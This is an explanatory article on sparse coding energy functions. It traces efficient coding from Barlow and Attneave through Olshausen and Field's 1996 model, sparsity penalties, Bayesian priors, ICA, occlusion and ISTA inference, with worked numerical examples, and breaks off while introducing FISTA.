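# Sparse coding energy functions: trading reconstruction error against sparseness, from Olshausen and Field to sparse autoencoders

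## What is efficient coding, and why might a visual system use a sparse code?

Sparse coding represents each input with a few active elements drawn from a large set. Neuroscientists developed it to explain how the brain handles images, and machine-learning researchers now use a close relative, the sparse autoencoder, to look for interpretable components inside language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1996, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Their energy function, a quantity to minimise, adds a penalty for reconstructing an image badly to a penalty for spreading activity over many elements. Minimising it on photographs of natural scenes produced small edge-like patterns, much like those that drive certain neurons in the visual cortex.

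They tried this because of efficient coding, the hypothesis that evolution and development have adapted sensory neurons to represent, without waste, the signals an animal encounters.

### Redundancy and the minimum-entropy code

Sensory signals are predictable. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, and contours tend to continue in the same direction, so an observer who knows part of an image can guess much of the rest. In information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, such a signal is redundant, meaning that it uses more of a channel's capacity than its information requires.

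The psychologist Fred Attneave demonstrated the point with a guessing game in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954). He divided a simple picture, a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall, into 4,000 cells. Subjects went through the cells row by row, guessing the colour of each until they got it right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. Six subjects made between 13 and 26 errors each, mostly where the colour changed and especially where a contour turned a corner. A picture with only three flat colours is unusually easy to guess. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reports a harder test by Daniel Kersten, whose subjects filled in missing pixels in digital images that used four bits per pixel. From their success rate, Kersten estimated that each pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information.

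Attneave concluded that perception strips away some of this redundancy. The physiologist Horace Barlow applied this idea to neurons. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that each relay on a sensory pathway recodes its input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Since nerve fibres signal with impulses, he expected each relay to limit their number by producing few for common inputs and allowing more for rare ones.

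Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. At any instant each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs, four possible outputs and 24 reversible ways of matching them. Suppose, for illustration, that both inputs are silent 90% of the time, both fire 6% of the time, A fires alone 3% of the time and B fires alone 1% of the time. A code can use fewer impulses by matching the most common input, silence, to the silent output, and the rarest, B alone, to the output in which both X and Y fire. If A alone then triggers X, and A and B together trigger Y, the average number of impulses drops from 0.16 to 0.11 per instant. In this code, X fires exactly when A and B differ.

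The recoding has made the fibres more nearly independent too. Entropy measures the average unpredictability of a signal in bits. The entropies of A and B, taken one at a time, add up to 0.80 bits; those of X and Y add up to 0.61. The pair taken jointly carries 0.60 bits before and after, because the code is reversible. In general, for units with activities a₁ to aₙ,

H(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ H(a₁) + … + H(aₙ),

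and the two sides are equal only when the units are statistically independent. The gap between them measures how much the units duplicate one another. If the recoding preserves information, the left side stays fixed, and any reduction in the individual entropies on the right must close the gap. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, called this approach minimum entropy coding, and argued that independent elements let an animal form associations with combinations of elements as well as with single ones. The condition about preserving information matters a great deal. Without it, the code with the lowest entropy is permanent silence.

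Barlow later gave up part of the hypothesis. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he pointed out that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. A system built to compress its input would not use so many more neurons than input fibres. He now thought using few neurons was a bad idea, but still saw merit in keeping few of them *active*, because a neuron that is usually silent makes the regularity it detects easy to see.

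### Simple cells

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons are simple cells, which respond roughly linearly to light and dark in a small part of the visual field. The pattern of light and dark that drives a cell is its receptive field.

A theory of V1 should explain three properties of simple-cell receptive fields. They are localised, meaning that each covers one small, continuous region. They are oriented, meaning that the region consists of parallel excitatory and inhibitory strips, so the cell responds most strongly to a bar or edge at the same angle. They are also bandpass, meaning that the cell responds only within a band of spatial frequencies, typically one to two octaves wide (an octave is a doubling). Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, and is high for fine detail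 and low for broad shading. Vision scientists often approximate the shape of these receptive fields with a Gabor function, which is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

If neurons have adapted to natural images, the statistics of those images should account for these shapes. The best-known regularity is in the power spectrum, which measures how much of an image's variation lies at each spatial frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, found that amplitude in six photographs of natural scenes fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, and power therefore as 1/f². An octave band covers an area of the two-dimensional frequency plane that grows as f², so every octave has about the same total energy. Images with this property look statistically alike at any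 magnification, and Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considered this scale invariance perhaps their most notable feature.

The power spectrum contains exactly the same information as the correlations between pairs of pixels. It omits phase, the position at which each sinusoidal component has its peaks and troughs, and edges depend on phase. A sharp step from dark to light is a sum of sinusoids of many frequencies that all line up at one place. Shifting them at random leaves the power spectrum unchanged but turns the edge into cloudy noise. Conversely, whitening filters an image so that all frequencies have about equal power, which removes the pairwise correlations, but Simoncelli and Olshausen note that a whitened photograph is still full of visible lines and contours.

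Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, tested the same point on a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They synthesised one image to match the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart. It showed none of the original's oriented structure, because it takes at least three points to define an orientation. A second image, which matched the statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks, reproduced the local strokes.

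This is why principal component analysis, the obvious tool for removing redundancy, fails here. It finds a set of perpendicular patterns, ordered by how much of the variance in the data each captures, such that the weights on different patterns are uncorrelated. It uses only pairwise correlations. In natural images, the correlation between two pixels depends, to a good approximation, only on the displacement between them. Multiplying a sinusoidal pattern by a correlation matrix of that form gives the same sinusoid, scaled by the power at its frequency. The principal components are by definition the patterns that the matrix only rescales, so they are sinusoids, apart from effects at the borders of a patch. A sinusoid stretches across the whole patch, so it doesn't resemble the localised receptive field of any simple cell.

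Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components for 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes and found what this argument predicts. A few of the leading components look oriented, but only because they mix a small number of low frequencies. Noise with the same power spectrum but random phases has no edges, yet its components look identical. Whitening the data first does not help, because every rotation of whitened data is also uncorrelated, so covariance gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

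### The linear image model and two kinds of sparseness

Because simple cells are fairly linear, Olshausen and Field kept the linear form of principal component analysis and changed the criterion. They modelled an image patch x, a list of pixel values, as a weighted sum of patterns:

x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ = Φa.

The patterns φᵢ are the basis functions, and the matrix Φ that holds them as columns is the dictionary. Every image uses the same dictionary but has its own coefficients aᵢ, which together form its code.

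Basis functions need not be perpendicular, and a dictionary of them is overcomplete if it has more basis functions than the input has dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary gives many equally accurate codes for the same image, so choosing among them requires another criterion, such as sparseness. For example, a two-pixel image might be coded with the basis functions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The image (1, 1) equals the sum of the first two, but it also equals the third alone, so a sparse code uses only the third.

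"Sparse" has two easily confused meanings. Population sparseness means that few units are active for any one image. Lifetime sparseness means that any one unit is active for few images, so a histogram of its activity has a tall peak at zero and long tails. A code can have population sparseness without lifetime sparseness. If the same tenth of the units represented every image, each image would have a sparse description, but those units would almost always be active. Principal components of natural images behave somewhat like this, with the low-frequency ones carrying most of the energy in every image. Olshausen and Field wanted both kinds of sparseness, with few coefficients active at once and a different few for each image.

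Lifetime sparseness connects the model to Barlow. For a given variance, a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy, and a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails has lower entropy. Seeking sparse coefficients that preserve the image is therefore one way to seek a minimum-entropy code. Whether it is a good way depends on the images, since Gaussian noise, for example, has no sparse structure to find.

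### Evidence that natural images are sparse

Field's 1987 paper gave the first evidence of such structure. He encoded six photographs with arrays of Gabor-like units, holding the total number of units roughly constant and varying how broadly each was tuned to spatial frequency. For each bandwidth, he measured the share of the total variance that came from the most active 1%, 5% or 20% of units. On an artificial image of scattered dots, the most broadly tuned units concentrated the variance best, since they behave most like single pixels. On a sum of ten gratings, the most narrowly tuned units did best. For nearly all of the natural scenes, the best bandwidth was between these extremes, at 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, close to the values physiologists had measured in simple cells.

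He noted that the code cannot reduce total redundancy, because it has as many units as the image has pixels and loses no information. Instead, it converts correlations between pixels into a lopsided distribution of activity within each unit, which a later stage can exploit by using only the strongly active units. Barlow's revised position in 2001 is close to this view.

Field acknowledged that six images prove little, and *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) extended the measurements to 55 calibrated scenes. It used kurtosis, which rises as a distribution becomes more sharply peaked with heavier tails. Kurtosis was highest when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Field attributed this to structure in the phase spectrum, which principal component analysis discards.

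One reason a brain might use a sparse code is that it balances capacity against ease of reading. Olshausen describes this trade-off in his lecture slides *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, using a population of N units that are each on or off. A dense code, which allows any combination of units, can represent 2ᴺ different things, but later neurons have difficulty reading it. A local code, which uses one unit per thing, is trivial to read but can represent only N things. A sparse code with K active units falls between the two and can represent roughly Nᴷ things. With 100 units and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, and a neuron reading the code has only a handful of active inputs.

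Barlow's 2001 argument about learning seems the stronger one. To learn what predicts food or danger, an animal has to estimate how often various things occur. In a dense code each unit fires for many unrelated inputs, which distorts any count based on its activity. In the simplest model that Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin analysed, telling R inputs apart takes only log₂R units, but counting them reliably and efficiently takes about R. For a thousand inputs, that is about ten units versus a thousand. Sparse activity can also raise the storage capacity of some networks thought to work as associative memories. *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* (Rolls and Treves, 1990) uses simple formal models to examine how general this benefit is. Impulses also use energy, and a mostly silent population fires fewer of them.

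These are all reasons for sparseness in general, and none implies an oriented receptive field. They also leave out what the animal is trying to do. Simoncelli and Olshausen consider this a serious weakness of efficient coding, which requires neurons to represent information efficiently but doesn't specify which information is worth having.

Field began with functions that were already localised, oriented and bandpass, and adjusted their proportions. His measurements show that simple-cell-like functions give sparse descriptions of natural scenes, but they leave open whether a search for sparse descriptions would arrive at those functions without assuming these properties. Several groups had trained algorithms on natural images, hoping that simple-cell shapes would emerge. Some of the algorithms that relied on covariance produced oriented, bandpass filters, but only with extra constraints,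 such as forcing each function to be spatially local. Olshausen and Field presented their own results at a workshop at the University of Stirling in September 1995. By their account, no earlier algorithm had learned a set of functions that spanned the space of images and were localised, oriented and bandpass.

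## What does the energy function measure?

Field had scored sets of functions that he designed himself. To let an algorithm find the set, Olshausen and Field needed a single number for how well a dictionary and a code serve a given image. Their energy function supplies one:

E = ½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

Here x is the image patch, Φ is the dictionary and a is the code, so Φa is the reconstruction. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries, so the error term is half the total squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. S is the sparsity penalty on each coefficient in a, and Σ adds up these penalties. The positive constant λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to lower the total penalty by one unit. The word "energy" comes from physics, where systems settle into low-energy states. Machine-learning researchers usually call such a quantity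 a loss or an objective.

Olshausen and Field wrote the function without the ½ and divided each coefficient by a scale constant before applying S. Leaving out the ½ only doubles the λ needed to produce a given code. The scale constant matters more, for reasons that depend on the penalty.

### Why the error term is not enough

With the overcomplete dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), every code of the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t) perfectly reconstructs the earlier two-pixel image (1, 1). The two codes already described have t = 0 and t = 1. Setting t = −5 gives (6, 6, −5), whose large coefficients mostly cancel. The error term is zero for all of these codes, so minimizing it doesn't single one out.

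The penalty breaks the tie between these codes. If S is the absolute value, the penalty is 2|1 − t| + |t|, which is lowest at t = 1, where only one basis function has a nonzero coefficient.

The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficient, so the code that minimises E is (0, 0, 1 − λ/2) rather than (0, 0, 1). With λ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.9 and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0.9), slightly too faint. As λ approaches zero, the code approaches (0, 0, 1) and the penalty serves only to break the tie. At λ = 0 the tie returns. At λ = 2 or more, every coefficient is zero, which is the permanently silent code that Barlow's condition about preserving information was meant to exclude. The error term enforces that condition only while λ is small enough.

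### Which penalties favour sparse codes

Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x|, where x is a single coefficient, and got qualitatively similar results. Summed over the coefficients, all three penalties are lower for the code (1, 0) than for (0.707, 0.707). The squares of the coefficients sum to 1 in both codes, but the second divides the activity equally between two units.

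| Penalty | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 1 | 1.414 |
| log(1 + x²) | 0.693 | 0.811 |
| −exp(−x²) | −1.368 | −1.213 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |

All three of the 1996 penalties are lower for the concentrated code, because each rises ever more slowly as the squared coefficient grows. Putting more activity into a unit that is already active therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a silent one. The squared penalty, which statisticians often use to keep coefficients small, rises at a constant rate, so it is the same for both codes. An x⁴ penalty would be lower for the code that spreads activity out.

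The squared penalty is the same for all codes of equal length, but codes that reconstruct an image equally well usually differ in length, so in practice the penalty favors some over others. Of all the exact codes for (1, 1), (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) has the lowest squared penalty, and it uses every basis function. The penalty favors several small coefficients over one large one whenever the basis functions overlap enough for several to represent together what one could represent alone.

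The scale constant matters for a similar reason. Close to zero, log(1 + x²) nearly equals x². Without scaling, the logarithmic penalty selects roughly (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) in the same example, which is hardly sparse. Dividing each coefficient by 0.1 first makes it select about (0.005, 0.005, 0.995). So the constant determines which coefficients count as small. In one of their two 1996 papers, Olshausen and Field tied it to the typical size of each coefficient. With |x|, rescaling is equivalent to changing λ. In the formula for E above, S includes any such scaling.

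### Counting active units and summing their activity

The most literal measure of sparseness is L0, the number of non-zero coefficients. The codes in the table have L0 values of 1 and 2. Some methods set a limit on L0 and minimise the error within that limit, instead of using L0 as a penalty. *Quality Versus Sparsity in Image Recovery by Dictionary Learning Using Iterative Shrinkage* (2025) describes this formulation as traditional in dictionary learning.

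The energy is hard to minimize with an L0 penalty. A count of active units doesn't indicate which units to switch on, so finding a guaranteed minimum may require trying the combinations, and there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 basis functions from 192. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values, which is the same as the |x| penalty.

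L1 is easier to minimize because it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The error term is also convex in the code, and so is the sum of the two. If no small change to the code lowers a convex function, no other code gives a lower value. This guarantee holds only while the dictionary is fixed. With the L1 penalty, E is also convex in the dictionary when the code is fixed, but it is not convex in both together, because the error term contains their product.

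The penalties log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) aren't convex, so they can create local minima that aren't global. In the two-pixel example, with coefficients divided by 0.1, the logarithmic penalty has a second, worse minimum among the exact codes, near (0.98, 0.98, 0.02). An algorithm that starts close to that code and only moves downhill will stay there.

Whether a penalty produces exact zeros is a separate matter. Suppose that there is only one basis function, of length 1, and let b be its overlap with the image (multiply the two pixel by pixel and add up the results). The best coefficient minimises ½(b − a)² + λS(a). With λ = 0.5, a weak overlap of 0.4 and a strong overlap of 2 give the following coefficients:

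| Penalty | Convex? | Coefficient when b = 0.4 | Coefficient when b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | 0 | 2 |
| \|x\| (L1) | yes | 0 | 1.5 |
| log(1 + x²) | no | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| −exp(−x²) | no | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| x² | yes | 0.20 | 1 |

L1 gives exact zeros because its graph has a corner at zero, as *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) points out. Its slope is the same however small the coefficient, so a basis function must overlap with the image by more than λ to get a nonzero coefficient. The smooth penalties are flat at zero, so they barely penalize tiny coefficients and shrink weak ones without eliminating them. Two of the penalties from 1996 therefore produce codes that are sparse only in the sense that many values are near zero.

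As the last column shows, L1 subtracts λ from every coefficient that survives, including the strong ones, whereas L0 leaves them unchanged. Under certain conditions on the dictionary, the L1 and L0 solutions coincide, but in general L1 needs more active units for the same accuracy. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023) used the same energy function to compare L1 with several penalties closer to L0 on 137 natural images. At equal sparsity, L1 needed about 20 times as many basis functions as pixels to match the reconstruction error that the best alternative reached with about twice as many. This suggests that L1 is popular more because it is convenient than because it measures sparseness well.

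### The energy as a probability

A probabilistic reading, which Olshausen and Field credit to George Harpur, treats the energy function as a theory of how images arise. This gives a meaning to both λ and S, which have so far looked like arbitrary choices.

Suppose that each image patch comes from adding up basis functions and then some noise: x = Φa + ν. Let the noise ν be Gaussian, independent in every pixel, with variance σ². The probability of the patch, given the code, is then

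P(x | a) ∝ exp(−‖x − Φa‖² / 2σ²),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose also that, before anyone sees the image, each coefficient independently follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially:

P(aᵢ) = (1/2s) exp(−|aᵢ| / s).

The scale s is the average absolute value of a coefficient. This distribution is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the image is proportional to P(x | a) multiplied by the priors of all the coefficients. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

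−log P(a | x) = ‖x − Φa‖² / 2σ² + (1/s) Σᵢ|aᵢ| + constant.

Multiplying through by σ² doesn't change which code gives the lowest value, and yields

½‖x − Φa‖² + (σ²/s) Σᵢ|aᵢ| + constant.

This is E with the L1 penalty and λ = σ²/s. Minimising the energy therefore finds the most probable code for the image. The penalty is heavier when the coefficients are usually small, and when the image is noisy, because more of its content is noise that the code should not explain. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) gives the full derivation, although its λ stands for 1/σ² and multiplies the error term.

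Other penalties S correspond to other priors, proportional to exp(−βS(aᵢ)), with λ = βσ². The squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The logarithmic penalty gives a prior proportional to (1 + x²)^(−β), which is a Cauchy distribution when β = 1 and has much heavier tails than the Laplace distribution. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki used a "Cauchy-like" version with β = 2.5. They set the noise variance to 2.5% of the image variance, and at that level the reconstructions looked identical to the originals.

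The prior implied by the penalty −exp(−x²) matches no standard distribution, and Olshausen and Field described it as having "no precedent". It is not a proper probability distribution, because its total over all values is infinite. As a coefficient grows, the penalty levels off at zero, so the prior levels off at a positive value instead of falling to zero. The penalty still works in the energy function because the error term keeps coefficients from growing unless that improves the reconstruction.

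The same logarithms connect the energy to efficient coding. In an ideal code, an event of probability P takes −log₂P bits to describe, so improbable events need long descriptions. Up to constants, the penalty term is the length of a description of the coefficients, and the error term is the length of a description of what the reconstruction missed, so a low energy means a short total description. The energy only approximates this length, since the full probability of an image sums over every set of coefficients that could have produced it, while E uses only the best set. This approximation is why learning must separately control the norms of the basis functions.

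### How far to trust the prior

Choosing an L1 penalty does not imply a belief that coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, because a variable with that distribution is almost never exactly zero. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) shows that in regression problems with a Laplace prior, solutions drawn at random in proportion to their probability are not sparse. The exact zeros come from choosing the single most probable solution, which is sparse.

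*Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) calls it potentially misleading to interpret the penalty as a prior on the coefficients. The solution to a penalised problem is the most probable code under that prior, but it can also be the posterior mean, the probability-weighted average over all codes, under a quite different prior. Good results with L1 are therefore weak evidence that the coefficients of natural images are Laplace-distributed.

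There is direct evidence that the simple priors fit badly. In *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, Olshausen and Millman examined a coefficient from a dictionary trained with a Cauchy prior, with four times as many basis functions as pixels. Its values fell into an inactive state very close to zero and an active state with a broad range of values, rather than following the Cauchy curve. Lewicki and Olshausen likewise concluded that a Laplace prior is not sparse enough for overcomplete codes, in which some coefficients should be exactly zero for each image.

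The natural fix is a prior with two parts, one for inactive units and one for active units. If the inactive part puts all its probability at exactly zero, statisticians call the result a spike-and-slab prior, which *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (2026) recommends for separating relevant from irrelevant variables. This prior brings back the combinatorial difficulty of L0, because each unit is either on or off. Olshausen and Millman replaced the spike with a narrow Gaussian, added one or two broader ones, and learned their widths from natural images together with the basis functions. The priors were not sparse at first but became sparse during training, and the basis functions resembled those from earlier methods. When they instead imposed a prior with two separate peaks, the basis functions did not become localised, oriented and bandpass. The exact shape of a sparse prior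 thus seems to matter little for the learned basis functions, although it affects how well the model describes the coefficients.

### Independent component analysis as a special case

Independent component analysis, or ICA, finds a linear transformation of the data that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible. Researchers often use it to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. ICA is the sparse coding model restricted to have no noise and exactly as many basis functions as the input has dimensions.

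If the basis functions are also linearly independent, the matrix Φ then has an inverse, W, and each image has exactly one code, a = Wx. There is nothing left to trade off, because the reconstruction is always perfect. The probability of an image is the prior probability of its only code, corrected for how much the transformation stretches or compresses space:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(aᵢ) + log |det W|.

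The determinant, det W, is the factor by which W multiplies volumes. Maximising the average of this expression over many images is the standard maximum-likelihood form of ICA. With a sparse prior, the sum rewards coefficients close to zero. Maximising the sum alone would shrink W until every coefficient was zero, but the determinant term prevents this because it falls without limit as W shrinks. The error term in E likewise keeps the coefficients from all going to zero.

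Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, described this relationship between the sparse coding algorithm and the ICA algorithm that Tony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski had published the year before. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski derived a learning rule for overcomplete dictionaries and found that it closely resembles a standard ICA rule when the dictionary is a square matrix.

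In ICA, basis functions don't compete to explain the image, because the code is a fixed linear function of the image and each coefficient depends only on its own filter. With an overcomplete dictionary and a Laplace prior, the reconstruction is still linear in the code, but the best code is a nonlinear function of the image, because minimising the energy in effect selects a subset of basis functions to suit each image. When Lewicki and Sejnowski fitted a 64-sample segment of speech with 128 sinusoidal basis functions, a Gaussian prior required a far larger number of sizeable coefficients than a Laplace prior.

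### Squared error, independence and additivity

The probabilistic reading makes the assumptions behind the energy function easier to inspect. Squared error is the right measure of lost information if whatever the model leaves out resembles independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel. Natural images don't fit this assumption. Most of their power lies at low spatial frequencies, so squared error mainly measures how well a code captures broad shading and gives little weight to fine detail. Olshausen and Field whitened their images partly to counteract this. Squared error also doesn't reflect what a viewer would notice. For example, moving a sharp edge by one pixel can produce a large error in an image that looks unchanged.

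Summing S over the coefficients amounts to assuming that they are independent. This assumption becomes less accurate as the dictionary grows, because neighbouring basis functions respond to the same structures. When Lewicki and Olshausen estimated how many bits it takes to store natural images with learned dictionaries, doubling the number of basis functions lowered the entropy of each coefficient but raised the total from about 4.1 to 6.8 bits per pixel. They suspected that both the independence assumption and their own approximations contributed to the increase. In *A Model for Learning Variance Components of Natural Images*, Karklin and Lewicki responded by replacing the independence assumption with a second layer that models how the coefficients vary together.

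The assumption that causes add up is the hardest to defend for images. Sound waves add, but objects in a scene hide one another, so where two branches cross, the pixels show the nearer one, not their sum. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, tested whether occlusion affects the receptive fields that sparse coding predicts. They trained two models that differed only in how components combine. One added the active basis functions, while the other took the value with the largest magnitude at each pixel. Units in both models were either on or off, and both models estimated sparsity and noise from the data.

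Both models learned many Gabor-like functions, but the model with the maximum rule also learned a much higher proportion of globular ones, which are roughly circular spots with a surround of opposite sign. This held across different kinds of preprocessing and dictionary sizes. The maximum rule also produced sparser codes, using four to five components per patch on average, against seven to eight for the additive model. Bornschein and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the extra globular functions, which is that two Gabor functions at right angles add up to something close to a spot. An additive model can therefore build spots from Gabor functions, while a model with the maximum rule has to learn them separately.

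Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice contain many globular receptive fields, more than the additive models predicted but generally fewer than the maximum rule predicted. This favours taking occlusion into account, though not decisively. Two earlier additive models also produced many globular fields, with sparsity levels set by hand. The on-off units probably account for part of the effect, since the additive model with such units learned more globular functions than standard sparse coding with continuous coefficients. The maximum rule is also only a rough approximation of occlusion, because it ignores which object is in front.

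Additive codes remain better at reproducing the image. On four example patches, standard sparse coding had normalised errors of 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive on-off model and 0.42 to 0.63 for the maximum rule. But it used many small coefficients that often matched no visible part of the patch. Bornschein and colleagues proposed a more direct test using neurons whose receptive fields share a location. If the additive model is right, the response to two crossing lines should differ markedly from the responses to each line alone, whereas the difference should be smaller under the maximum rule.

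## How is the best code for one input found?

The energy function ranks the possible codes for an image, but finding the best one requires a separate method. In independent component analysis, multiplying the image by a fixed matrix is enough. With an overcomplete dictionary and a sparsity penalty, an algorithm usually has to run a new search for each image. Researchers call this search inference, and the dictionary stays fixed while it runs.

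In a small example, two basis functions, φ₁ and φ₂, each have length 1, and their overlap φ₁·φ₂ is 0.6. The input x is φ₁ itself, and the energy uses the L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. The code with the lowest energy is (0.9, 0), even though (1, 0) reconstructs the input perfectly.

### Drive, competition and the pull towards zero

The simplest way to search is to start from some code and keep moving it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. To find that direction, expand the error term:

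½‖x − Φa‖² = ½‖x‖² − aᵀ(Φᵀx) + ½aᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)a.

Here Φᵀx lists the overlap of the image with each basis function, and ΦᵀΦ is a table of the overlaps of the basis functions with one another. Differentiating E with respect to the code and reversing the sign gives

da/dt = η[Φᵀx − (ΦᵀΦ)a − λS′(a)],

where η sets the speed and S′ is the slope of the penalty. Apart from the scale constants, this is the rule that Olshausen and Field used in 1996. For each image they let the coefficients follow it until the energy reached a minimum. They also read it as a network in which each unit receives a feedforward input, a recurrent input from the other units, and a self-inhibition that pushes its activity towards zero.

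In the example, the feedforward drive Φᵀx is (1, 0.6). The image contains none of φ₂, but the second unit still gets a drive of 0.6 because φ₂ resembles φ₁.

The competition term, (ΦᵀΦ)a, corrects for this. It subtracts from each unit's drive the overlap between that unit's basis function and the current reconstruction. This leaves Φᵀ(x − Φa), the overlap of each basis function with the residual, which is the part of the image not yet reconstructed. If the first coefficient has reached 0.9, its contribution along φ₂ is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which leaves the second unit a drive of only 0.06. This is less than the penalty's strength of 0.1, so the second coefficient stays at zero.

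This effect is called explaining away. The name comes from reasoning about causes. A wet lawn suggests rain, but much less so once one learns that the sprinkler was on. If the dictionary had contained only φ₂, the same image would have given it a coefficient of 0.5. A coefficient therefore depends on the other available basis functions as well as on the image. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, use the same mechanism to explain why some model neurons respond less to a bar when it grows longer, since other units then describe the long bar better. The effect can also reverse. If two basis functions have a negative overlap, positive activity in one unit raises the activity of the other.

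Leaving out the competition is costly. Subtracting λ once from each drive gives the code (0.9, 0.5), which counts the same content twice:

| Code | Error term | Penalty term | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

L1 shrinks active coefficients, so the best first coefficient is 0.9 rather than the true value of 1. The amount of shrinkage depends on which functions are active together. If the input is φ₁ + φ₂, the two functions reinforce each other, and the best code is (0.9375, 0.9375). If the input is φ₁ − φ₂, the best code is (0.75, −0.75), so each coefficient loses a quarter of its magnitude. A common remedy is to use L1 only to choose the active functions, then refit their coefficients by least squares without the penalty.

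### Iterative shrinkage

Gradient descent handles the L1 penalty badly because the slope of |a| jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so a coefficient that should be zero keeps stepping over it. The standard fix is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which several groups developed independently. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) contains a clear derivation.

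The difficulty lies in the term ½aᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)a, which ties all the coefficients together. Daubechies and colleagues replaced E with a surrogate that is easier to minimise. Given the current code aₖ, they added an extra term to the energy, which in the scaling used here is

½L‖a − aₖ‖² − ½‖Φ(a − aₖ)‖².

If L is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, this extra term is never negative, and it is zero at a = aₖ. So the surrogate lies on or above the true energy everywhere and touches it at the current code. Any step that lowers the surrogate must lower the energy too. The extra term also cancels the troublesome product, which leaves a separate one-dimensional problem for each coefficient. Solving these problems gives the update

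aₖ₊₁ = T(aₖ + ηΦᵀ(x − Φaₖ)), with η = 1/L.

The soft threshold function T moves each entry towards zero by ηλ, and sets entries with magnitude below ηλ to exactly zero. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, then a shrinkage step for the penalty.

In the example, the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ are 1.6 and 0.4, so the step size η is 1/1.6 = 0.625 and the threshold is 0.0625. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives 0.625 × (1, 0.6) = (0.625, 0.375), and shrinkage reduces this to (0.563, 0.313). At the next iteration, the residual's overlaps with the two functions are 0.25 and −0.05. The second overlap is negative because the second coefficient is now too large for the image, so that coefficient starts to fall.

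| Iteration | Code | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.563, 0.313) | 0.150 |
| 2 | (0.656, 0.219) | 0.125 |
| 3 | (0.727, 0.148) | 0.112 |
| 8 | (0.887, 0) | 0.0951 |
| limit | (0.9, 0) | 0.0950 |

The sum of the two coefficients reaches 0.875 at the first iteration and stays there through the seventh, while activity moves from the second unit to the first. This is slow because the two functions are similar, so swapping one for the other barely changes the reconstruction. With an overlap of 0.6, each iteration brings the difference between the coefficients a quarter of the remaining way to 1, compared with less than 3% of the way if the overlap were 0.95. Large overcomplete dictionaries contain many such near-duplicates.

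### Acceleration

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that after k iterations of ISTA the energy exceeds its minimum by at most L‖a₀ − a*‖²/2k, where a₀ is the starting code and a* a best one. Halving the guaranteed gap takes twice as many iterations. They then modified the algorithm, following an idea that Yurii Nesterov had published in 1983 for smooth functions. The result, FISTA, applies the same gradient and shrinkage steps to a point y slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the latest move:

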